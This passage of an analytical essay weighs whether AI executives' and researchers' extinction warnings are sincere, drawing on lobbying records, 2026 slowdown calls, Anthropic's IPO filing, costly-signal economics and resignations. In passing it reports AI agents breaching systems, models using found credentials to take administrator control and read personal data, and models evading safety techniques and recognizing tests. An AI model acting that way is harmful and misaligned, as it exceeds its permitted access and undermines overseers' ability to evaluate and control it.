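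Legislators may respond differently, because they can pass only so many laws in a session. Ng made this point to the senators, and it is the best argument left for the distraction charge. But it concerns the effect of the warnings, not the motives behind them. Hinton's warnings could displace a bill on deepfakes even though he has no product to protect.

### Responsibility put off to a later date

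The fourth charge is that executives talk about extinction because nobody can sue them for it yet. Supporting a conference on superintelligence in 2035 costs a company little, while a lawsuit over what its chatbot did last month may cost it millions. One common suspicion Lovely mentions is that the companies want to defer regulation to some unspecified future date.

The lobbying record fits this charge better than the others. OpenAI's leaders signed a one-sentence statement about extinction that imposed no duties, then opposed a bill that did. The company argued that the federal government should regulate the most capable models, but there was no federal law on the subject and no immediate prospect of one. OpenAI also took months to disclose its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal.

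But a vague commitment to safety would have served the same purpose without the word "extinction". Public warnings can also weaken a company's legal position, because negligence cases often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. A company whose chief executive has warned for years that its systems might escape control will struggle to convince a jury that it could not have foreseen an escape. The opposition to SB 1047 is poor evidence that executives invented their beliefs, though it is good evidence that they did not want to bear the burden of acting on them.

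### The calls of 2026 to slow down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies made a more specific request than the CAIS signatories had. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, warned of "a real risk" that automated AI research would speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace that work deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the statement does not mention extinction. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that people had to coordinate "to survive".

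Some of the signatories described as "employees" were senior leaders, including Amodei and other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. None of Meta's leaders had signed the earlier CAIS statement. The chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a younger company trying to catch up, also signed, which counts against the idea that the market leaders were protecting their position. The list doesn't show what share of the companies' employees agreed, and an Anthropic employee took little risk by signing a statement that the chief executive had also signed.

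Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI was now speeding up its own development and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is far short of extinction, but because the forecast has a date, Amodei risks being proved wrong much sooner than he would with a warning about the year 2100.

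Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. He said that some kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

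Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed Anthropic's CEO the same day. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Hassabis also supported him and Nadella indicated agreement.

President Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the alarm, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), a report from Ireland. The next day he called the concerns "a hoax" in a phone call that Jensen Huang played to a conference audience. His main argument was that slowing down would help China. He also asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to question their business sense, but if he was right that regulation would ruin their companies, the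 executives were not asking for it out of greed.

David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, accused Amodei of regulatory capture. He told the companies that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should slow down and stop pretending that they needed permission. Lazar and colleagues had challenged the CAIS signatories in much the same way in 2023. The same reply applies to both challenges: a company that stops alone leaves development to its rivals. Sacks also suggested that the companies wanted a slowdown because they would face huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

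The liability motive differs from the others because a company has little reason to fear lawsuits over a catastrophic cyberattack unless it thinks its models could cause one. So even if Sacks is right about why the executives spoke, their warning is still good evidence that they believed it, at least about cyberattacks. He also implies the opposite of the delay charge, since he claims the companies were worried about being liable soon.

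Chinese officials had a different complaint. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said "fear-mongering" and confrontation would only disrupt international cooperation on AI. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that Amodei had called for continued limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety could look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

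The Chinese suspicion is better supported than most, because chip controls directly weaken some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Amodei may sincerely fear what an authoritarian government would do with advanced AI, but his word on this is weaker evidence than his word on rogue agents, where his own company has had similar incidents. He also promised that a coordinated slowdown could happen "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which suggests he was not asking for a sacrifice.

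*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) states the American version of this concern well. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race, was about to sell shares to the public and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. He argued that even if Amodei's worry was genuine, that was no reason to let the industry police itself. His conclusion is about who should hold power over AI, and someone who thinks extinction is likely could accept it completely.

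*五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (roughly "Five men stage an 'AI doomsday' play", 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, attributes a selfish motive to each of the five. In its account, Amodei wants a higher share price, Altman wants an excuse to delay OpenAI's own listing, and Musk wants the leaders to wait while he catches up. It claims that Huang opposes a slowdown because he sells chips, and that Trump opposes one because data centers that raise electricity prices are a problem for him in the midterm elections.

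Each of these suggestions is plausible, and some are probably correct, but a motive proves little. If Amodei has a selfish reason to call for a slowdown and Huang has a selfish reason to reject one, we can't use their motives to work out which man is right about AI. People also disagree about whom a slowdown would help, so a critic can pick whichever effect makes the speaker look worse. Sacks thought a slowdown would protect the leaders from newer rivals, while the Wall Street analyst Dan Ives expected it to let rivals catch up.

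Share price movements on Monday 14 September are a rough test of whether alarm is good for business. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) reported that Nvidia fell more than 3% that morning and an index of chipmakers fell almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1% and 2%. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq as a whole lost 147 points, which is less than 1%.

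If the warnings were advertising, we would not expect this reaction from investors, but they were responding more to the prospect of a slowdown than to the danger itself. Oil prices and interest rates were also rising, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares. The rise in Alphabet and Microsoft shares suggests a commercial motive that critics had mostly overlooked. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the big companies could stop building data centers and collect the profits from those they already had. He also doubted that a slowdown was under way, because no company had announced a halt to training.

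### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published the documents for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026. US law lets investors sue over important false statements or omissions in such documents, and the directors who sign them can be personally liable. In September, the news site The State of AI had argued that Anthropic had until then risked unusually little by discussing extinction, because it had only been setting itself apart from its competitors, and that the filing would show what the company was willing to say under legal liability.

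Anthropic's S-1 filing describes concerns that advanced AI systems, without enough safeguards and oversight, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy (Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic acknowledged that these concerns exist "within our organization" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

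Some of Anthropic's IPO disclosures described past incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of the company's models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to take administrator control, collected more credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Investors could challenge these factual claims in court, so the claims deserve more trust than a general statement about the risk to humanity.

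The length of the warnings is a poor guide to concern about extinction, though reporters emphasized it. The warnings fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, a rival in AI. Mills counted 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, but 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no reason to warn about extinction.

Shareholders who lose money may also sue over risks that a company hid or minimized, but they hardly ever sue over risks it exaggerated. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to include extinction in the filing even if they thought it absurd. Leaving it out would have been reckless after so many of the company's staff had discussed it in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, had written in September that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and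 had put the chance above 10% within the decade. The filing is good evidence that people at Anthropic hold this belief, but it adds little evidence that they are right.

Anthropic's omissions are more informative. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. The sentence about existential risk gives no probability, whereas Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI, although Amodei had written six weeks earlier that companies should pursue this "very carefully, if at all".

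If warning of danger were Anthropic's best way to promote itself, we would expect the company to do it most when asking the public for tens of billions of dollars. In their letter to investors, the founders did use risk as a selling point. They presented the company as one that could be trusted with AI, and wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good". But the risk they described was much milder than the one Hubinger described.

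### Which way each group leans

Executives of AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to understate it, and the balance depends on the audience. When speaking to investors, customers, or legislators considering a specific bill, they have usually described the danger as smaller than they do elsewhere. They have more reason to overstate it when asking a government to restrict someone else, as with China's access to chips. Overall, their public statements probably understate how dangerous they believe AI is. The heads of chipmakers and of large companies with many other products lean even more clearly toward reassurance, which is partly why Nadella's support for a slowdown is notable.

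AI executives may sincerely overestimate the risk. It is flattering to think that your work will decide humanity's fate, and people who think so are more likely to start an AI company. This bias has nothing to do with money, so outsiders can't correct for it by checking who owns shares.

Most employees at AI companies own shares or hope to, and their careers depend on being well regarded in the industry, so they have a financial reason to say that things are under control. But a company founded by worried people attracts worried people, and in such an office it may be easier to agree that the danger is grave than to call it silly. Which effect is stronger probably differs between Anthropic and Meta.

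Academic researchers are the best check on the commercial explanation. Some receive grants from foundations that care about extinction, and frightening predictions attract more invitations than dull ones. But many more depend on enthusiasm for AI in general, and few people want to think their life's work is dangerous. If company interests were inflating the warnings, researchers in industry should report more fear than academics. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the median on the extinction questions was 5% for both groups. AI Impacts has since published its 2024 results, and Alexander reports that more than half of the 1,580 researchers surveyed, most of them academics, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. That is close to the 51% who did so in 2023 on the most alarming version of the question, so it may not represent a rise. Either way, the respondents answered privately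 and had no shares to promote.

Nonprofits that work on extinction risk probably tend to overstate it, as Ng said. An organization founded to fight a danger would lose its donors if it said the danger was small. The same is true of organizations that campaign against present harm, such as AlgorithmWatch, which compete for the attention of the same officials and some of the same funders.

Many of the critics who question the motives behind the warnings have commercial interests too. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, which benefit from free open models, and he joined Amazon's board in 2024. Sacks invests in technology startups. Yann LeCun worked for Meta when he dismissed the CAIS statement, and in 2025 he left to found a company based on the view that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. None of this shows that the critics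 are wrong, but a reader who discounts Amodei's warning because he runs Anthropic should discount Huang's reassurance at least as heavily, because a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales.

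## Warnings that cost the speaker something

Company heads such as Dario Amodei may profit from their warnings, but some people have given up or risked money or a job to warn about extinction. Listeners tend to trust these people more, and there are reasons from both economics and law to do so.

### How a price separates believers from everyone else

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can pick out productive workers when every applicant claims to be one. In his simplest example, a worker produces either 1 or 2 units of value, and employers can't see which. Getting y units of education costs less productive workers y and more productive workers y/2, because the more productive find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

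A less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − y*, which is worse than the 1 he would get without studying if y* is above 1. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. If employers set the requirement, y*, anywhere between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers will study. Employers can then reliably identify them by their diplomas, even though in this example education teaches them nothing useful.

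The same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose attention is worth b to anyone who gets it, whether or not they believe what they are saying. Acting on a sincere belief is worth a further v to people who have one, perhaps because they hope to prevent a disaster or would hate themselves for keeping quiet. If speaking costs c, a person without the belief gains b − c by speaking and a believer gains b + v − c. Only believers speak when

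b < c < b + v

If b is $0.2 million and v is $2 million, a cost of $1.5 million lies between the limits of $0.2 million and $2.2 million.

| Cost of speaking | Net gain without the belief | Net gain with the belief | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | $0.1 million | $2.1 million | Both |
| $1.5 million | −$1.3 million | $0.7 million | Believers only |
| $3 million | −$2.8 million | −$0.8 million | Nobody |

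At a cost of $0.1 million, both types speak, so a listener learns nothing from the warning about what the speaker believes. In the last row, speaking is so expensive that even believers keep quiet, so their silence is not evidence that they are unworried.

American courts use a similar idea. They normally refuse to hear second-hand reports of what an absent person said, but federal rules make an exception for a statement against interest, meaning one so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the exception to the damaging parts of a statement. A man caught with cocaine had admitted knowing about it but said that it belonged to someone else. His admission hurt him, but blaming another man might have helped him, so the court would not treat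 the accusation as more credible because it came with the admission.

### What it cost to sign the CAIS statement

For most people, signing the CAIS statement took no more effort than answering an email. Few signatories risked their jobs, and company heads signed alongside their own staff. The statement belongs in the first row of the table because anyone who would enjoy being associated with Hinton and Bengio had a reason to sign.

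Signing still had a small downside. Most people dislike putting their name to something they think is false, and an academic who signed early might have expected some ridicule. But the risk of ridicule fell with every famous name the organizers added. CAIS wanted to make the subject respectable, and the more it succeeded, the less readers could infer about a person from their signature.

### Hinton's retirement and Kokotajlo's shares

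Hinton gave up fairly little by leaving Google in May 2023, although his departure looks like a costly signal. He was 75, and ten years earlier he and two of his students had sold their company to Google for $44 million. He kept his share of the money and his emeritus position at the University of Toronto. He said he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved very responsibly. He also said he was getting too old for technical work, which suggests he was about to retire anyway.

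Geoffrey Hinton's warnings gained him a much larger audience, although he was already the best-known researcher in his field. His 2024 Nobel Prize was for work he had done decades before, so it was hardly a reward for the warnings. It probably hurt him more to tell the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. It is hard to see why he would say so unless he had changed his mind about AI.

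Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more. He worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put at risk about $1.7 million in equity. He said this was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

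In the end, Kokotajlo kept both his shares and his freedom to speak. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity.

His refusal to sign is still evidence of sincerity, because what matters is the cost he expected at the time. Even if he had seen a one-in-five chance that OpenAI would back down, his expected loss would have been about $1.36 million. He could not count on fame to make up for it, since few people outside the field had heard of him. Of all the cases here, his is the clearest evidence of sincere belief. He told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

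The agreements also make it harder to interpret the silence of other people who left OpenAI before May 2024. Some may have had no worries, while others may have kept quiet about theirs because they needed the money.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed dangers ranging from greater inequality to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

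Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Anonymity reduces the risk of losing a job, but it also removes nearly all the personal benefit of attention. With so little to gain, even a small chance of discovery is enough to put off someone who doesn't believe the warning. However, readers can't judge what an anonymous signatory knows.

The protections the signatories wanted would also make later warnings weaker signals. If companies can't punish critics, c falls, perhaps below b, and people with no strong belief may start to speak as well. The protections are still worth having, because an insider who is free to describe a failed safety test gives regulators a fact they can check, and a checked fact is more useful than proof that the speaker was willing to suffer.

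A proposal in New York would raise the reward for speaking instead. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing on AI* (2026), the City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, sponsored a bill to give whistleblowers a share of any fines that the authorities recover from AI companies. This would attract fewer opportunists than simply raising b, because the money depends on a violation that someone else has confirmed, so a false report would usually earn nothing. The bill could bring out useful evidence about broken rules, but it would do little for warnings about extinction, because the risk of extinction is not itself a violation that the authorities can fine.

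### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that can improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

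Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He pointed out that he therefore had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to want that company to do well, but he attacked it anyway. Most researchers who had resigned over safety before him, particularly those from Google, had worked for years and had presumably collected their shares before leaving.

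The most telling part is the timing, because Coxon could have waited two months, made the same speech, and kept some stock in a company that was about to go public. He told Wired that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face in July had helped persuade him to speak. He did not say how much the shares were worth, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much he gave up.

Coxon's posts gained him an audience of more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and by the next evening he was on CNN. He also agreed to testify at the New York City Council's hearing on 5 October. But he said he was leaving the industry altogether, which meant giving up future pay as well as the shares.

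Coxon's account contains less direct evidence of wrongdoing than the publicity suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explained that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure they were under. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what he expected and what he had heard colleagues say, but not of hidden wrongdoing.

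### Evan Hubinger's reply

Less than 90 minutes after Coxon posted about what AI developers believe, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied with his estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. He agreed with Coxon but did not resign. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

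Hubinger accepted no certain loss by posting his warning. He kept his job, and he had little reason to expect dismissal because his company's chief executive has published estimates at least as alarming. But he risked his employer's goodwill and the value of its shares. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the post might complicate Anthropic's coming stock offering. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, described the post as something no public relations team would have approved.

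The rule in *Williamson* is useful here because some parts of Hubinger's post went against his interest more than others. His remark that Anthropic was trying its best helped his employer, so the rest of the post does not make it more credible. The 10% figure might put off customers, but it also fits Anthropic's reputation as the developer that takes danger seriously. The admission that there was no plan is most clearly against his interest, because finding one is his job and he was publicly telling people, including potential investors, that his field was not on course to succeed.

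### How colleagues and Hinton responded

Other insiders agreed with Coxon over the next two days. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Senior staff usually own more shares, so this pattern runs against their financial interest, and they also see more of the evidence. But many of Anthropic's senior people joined early because they were already worried, which would produce the same pattern.

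Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected several replies from people with experience of other companies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He did not know how likely literal extinction was, but he found the pace of development terrifying and thought humanity would need luck to avoid the various ways AI could go badly.

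Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Hinton told BBC Newsnight on 9 September that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

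These replies are weaker signals than Coxon's resignation. Hinton had been giving similar figures for years and had no employer to offend. The others spoke after Hubinger, and publicly agreeing with a senior colleague is safer than speaking alone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. He may well have meant it, but nobody had offered him that exchange, and he gave up nothing by saying it.

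More insiders spoke later that month in video testimonials collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quoted Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Nanda had also signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name in 2024, while working at DeepMind. He still worked there two years later, which suggests an established researcher can speak openly without ruining their career. There may still be a subtler penalty, since participants said the companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution.

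### Fame and second careers

A skeptic can answer that quitting in protest is now a good career move. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* made him far better known than he had been at OpenAI. Coxon became famous overnight. If a person values attention at $1.6 million, a cost of $1.5 million no longer deters them from giving a warning they don't believe.

The objection is stronger for Coxon than for Kokotajlo, because by 2026 Kokotajlo's example had shown that a resignation could bring fame. But the objection still depends on how much fame a person could expect before resigning, and most people who leave a company over safety do not reach 100 million readers. If Coxon thought he had a 5% chance of fame worth $5 million to him, its expected value was $250,000, which would probably not have replaced his shares, let alone a career in the best-paid branch of his profession.

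Coxon's sacrifice will look smaller if he takes a well-paid post as a commentator, and larger if he leaves the industry for ordinary work, as he said he would. Either way, the objection doesn't apply to the anonymous signatories of 2024, who could not become famous by signing.

### The people who make no news

News coverage of resignations is also selective. Reporters write about the researcher who quits in fear, but not about the colleague who thinks she is exaggerating and stays. Zeteo included its nine experts because they had warned of the danger, so their agreement with Coxon doesn't show how many people at the same companies disagreed.

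Suppose the leading companies employ 5,000 researchers and engineers, and the danger is negligible. If 1% of them wrongly came to fear extinction and a tenth of those resigned in public, there would still be five public resignations. So we might expect a handful even if AI were safe. The rate of such resignations and the reasons everyone else gave for leaving would be more informative, but no company publishes these.

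Insiders who think the risk is low also have no easy way to show their sincerity through sacrifice. Staying in a well-paid job doesn't show it, because the pay is reason enough to stay. If someone gave up a good position at an organization that campaigns against AI extinction risk, and lost friends and income, to say that the danger was small, they would deserve as much credit for sincerity as Coxon does.

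VandeHei and Allen offer some evidence less exposed to this filter. They wrote that they had been talking with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months and had found them increasingly "spooked". Private conversations bring no fame, although the people who talk to reporters are not a random sample either. Their account fits Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private than in the press, whereas the marketing theory would predict the opposite.

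### Sincere people can be wrong

Even conclusive proof that someone believes a warning doesn't show that the warning is true. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, was clearly sincere when he spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that the Day of Judgment would begin on 21 May 2011, but his prediction was wrong.

Suppose Coxon's sacrifice makes listeners certain that he believes AI could kill everyone. If someone in his position would have a 60% chance of coming to believe this when the danger is serious and a 30% chance when it is negligible, his belief favors serious danger by a likelihood ratio of 2. The ratio would still be 2 if he had given up ten times as much money, because listeners already have no doubt about his honesty. Only greater knowledge or better judgment on his part would make the warning stronger evidence.

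Coxon was better informed than Fitzpatrick, since he had worked on the systems he was talking about. He told Mills, for example, that models recognizing when they are being tested had become an everyday part of the work. But informed people interpret the same facts differently. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security failures, and that better security practice might be the easier place to start. He also said that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Anthropic first described its models' break-ins mainly as operational failures, but after finding a fourth case it put more emphasis on the models' recklessness and biased reasoning.

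Sincere estimates also differ far too much for all of them to be right. Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, while LeCun thought it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner also quoted Hinton, who had told CNN in August that anyone who offers such a probability, himself included, is "really just making a wild guess".

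### People who fear extinction and keep building

If giving something up to warn about AI shows belief in the danger, then continuing to profit from AI might show disbelief. The companies whose leaders signed the CAIS statement went on building more capable systems, and Hubinger still works for one of them. Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician who thinks predictions of imminent extinction are irresponsible, calls it a paradox that some of the people pursuing AI most aggressively signed the statement (Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Many people conclude more bluntly that nobody who truly expected their work to have a 10% chance of killing everyone would keep doing it.

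Staying in the job is weak evidence that an ordinary employee doesn't fear extinction. An engineer who fears it may stay because she would soon be replaced and thinks her leaving would make no difference. Suppose that each year 98% of researchers who see no danger stay in their jobs, and so do 90% of those who fear extinction. A listener who thought it 50% likely that a researcher was afraid would lower that to about 48% on learning that she had stayed. Hubinger has an even better reason to stay, since he works on making AI safe and his departure might leave fewer people doing so. Coxon's research made models more capable, so it was harder for him to say that he was needed.

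Chief executives can't use the same excuse, because a leading company that stopped would at least change the course of the industry. They reply that the race would continue and a less careful developer would take the lead. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI and started the rival company in 2021, have long presented it as the more responsible developer.

This reply can be correct. Suppose a company believes that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it drops out and 15% if it stays, because it would handle the most dangerous systems better than its rivals. Staying is then safer, although 15% is still terribly high. But the company's presence also makes its rivals hurry. If that pressure adds 6 percentage points, the chance if it stays rises to 21%, and it should leave. The argument depends on how much the company's better handling reduces the risk and how much the pressure on its rivals increases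 it. Nobody can measure either well, and the people estimating them become rich if the answer is to stay.

Some insiders think their employers have the estimates wrong. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies were exaggerating how far this was purely a coordination problem and should just slow down. Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026. Both their companies released new models that month, though OpenAI also said it was holding back a more powerful one.

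### Telling the reply from a rationalization

A company that stays in the race only because others would continue, unlike one that merely wants to win, should want laws that bind everyone, since those laws would restrain its rivals too. OpenAI and Google failed this test when they opposed California's SB 1047, unless their objections to the bill were serious enough to outweigh its effect on their rivals.

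Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is harder to defend. In May 2023 he, Altman and Sutskever published a post that mentioned existential risk and proposed an international authority to inspect the most advanced AI projects. Two years later he and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Someone who believed that competition was forcing his company to risk human survival would have had better uses for the money, even if he objected only to badly designed rules. Brockman reportedly withdrew his support in the autumn of 2026, after an intense backlash, so the withdrawal reveals little about his beliefs.

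Another test is what a company does when it is ahead. If it fears being overtaken by someone careless, it can slow down when the nearest rival is six months behind, and it should spend some of those months on safety. If it speeds up whether it is ahead or behind, fear of a rival is probably not the reason. Outsiders could apply this test if companies recorded at the time how far along they thought their rivals were, and let an auditor see those estimates later. The records would also show whether fear of China fell when Chinese developers turned out to be further behind than expected.

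Companies could also say in advance what would make them stop. For example, a company could promise to pause if two named competitors accept the same inspection. It gives up little by making this promise, but keeping it once the competitors agree would be a costly signal in Spence's sense. If the company raised a new objection instead, that would suggest that the race had been an excuse for not stopping.

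The executives could fail these tests and still be sincere about the danger. People can fear something and still persuade themselves that the safest course is the one that pays them best. Such rationalization is a reason to distrust their judgment about whether to keep building, but it does little to weaken their warning about what they are building.

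## How earlier warnings by scientists turned out

Scientists have often warned of harm before anyone could demonstrate it, and we now know how the older warnings turned out. If most proved right, that would be a reason to take AI researchers more seriously, whatever their motives. But hardly anyone has tried to count how many did. The closest thing to a systematic study comes from the European Environment Agency, a European Union body that collects environmental data.

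### The search for false alarms

The agency published its first volume of case studies in 2001. The 14 cases included asbestos, collapsing fisheries and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. In each, governments had early warnings but took no preventive action. The editors also invited industry representatives to suggest precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found no example strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, which mentioned the Y2K computer bug as a candidate for later study.

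Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that someone had described as overregulation or a needless scare for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more on the scale they used) that the activity did not pose it. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

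| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Evidence unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. But critics of regulation had already dismissed all 88 warnings on their list, so the finding that only four were false alarms tests the critics' judgment rather than measuring how often scientists' warnings turn out false. The critics judged badly, since the dangers they had dismissed included ozone loss and global warming.

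The definition also leaves out failures that matter when judging a warning. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong, but it doesn't count as a false alarm here because no government stopped the vaccinations. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, with 32 cases undecided. The standard for a real risk is also generous. Acid rain qualifies because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although an American government assessment in 1996 found no known harm to most forests. A warning can therefore count as correct when the damage was much smaller than people feared, which would be a serious weakness in a test of warnings about extinction.

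The European Environment Agency had a stake in the answer because it promotes the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious suspected danger before they have proof. The preface to the 2013 volume begins by saying that there is "something profoundly wrong with the way we are living today". In a commentary for the Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, called the report highly political and objected to the narrow definition. The group was right about the definition, but it wrongly claimed that the report treated the MMR question as still open. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try.

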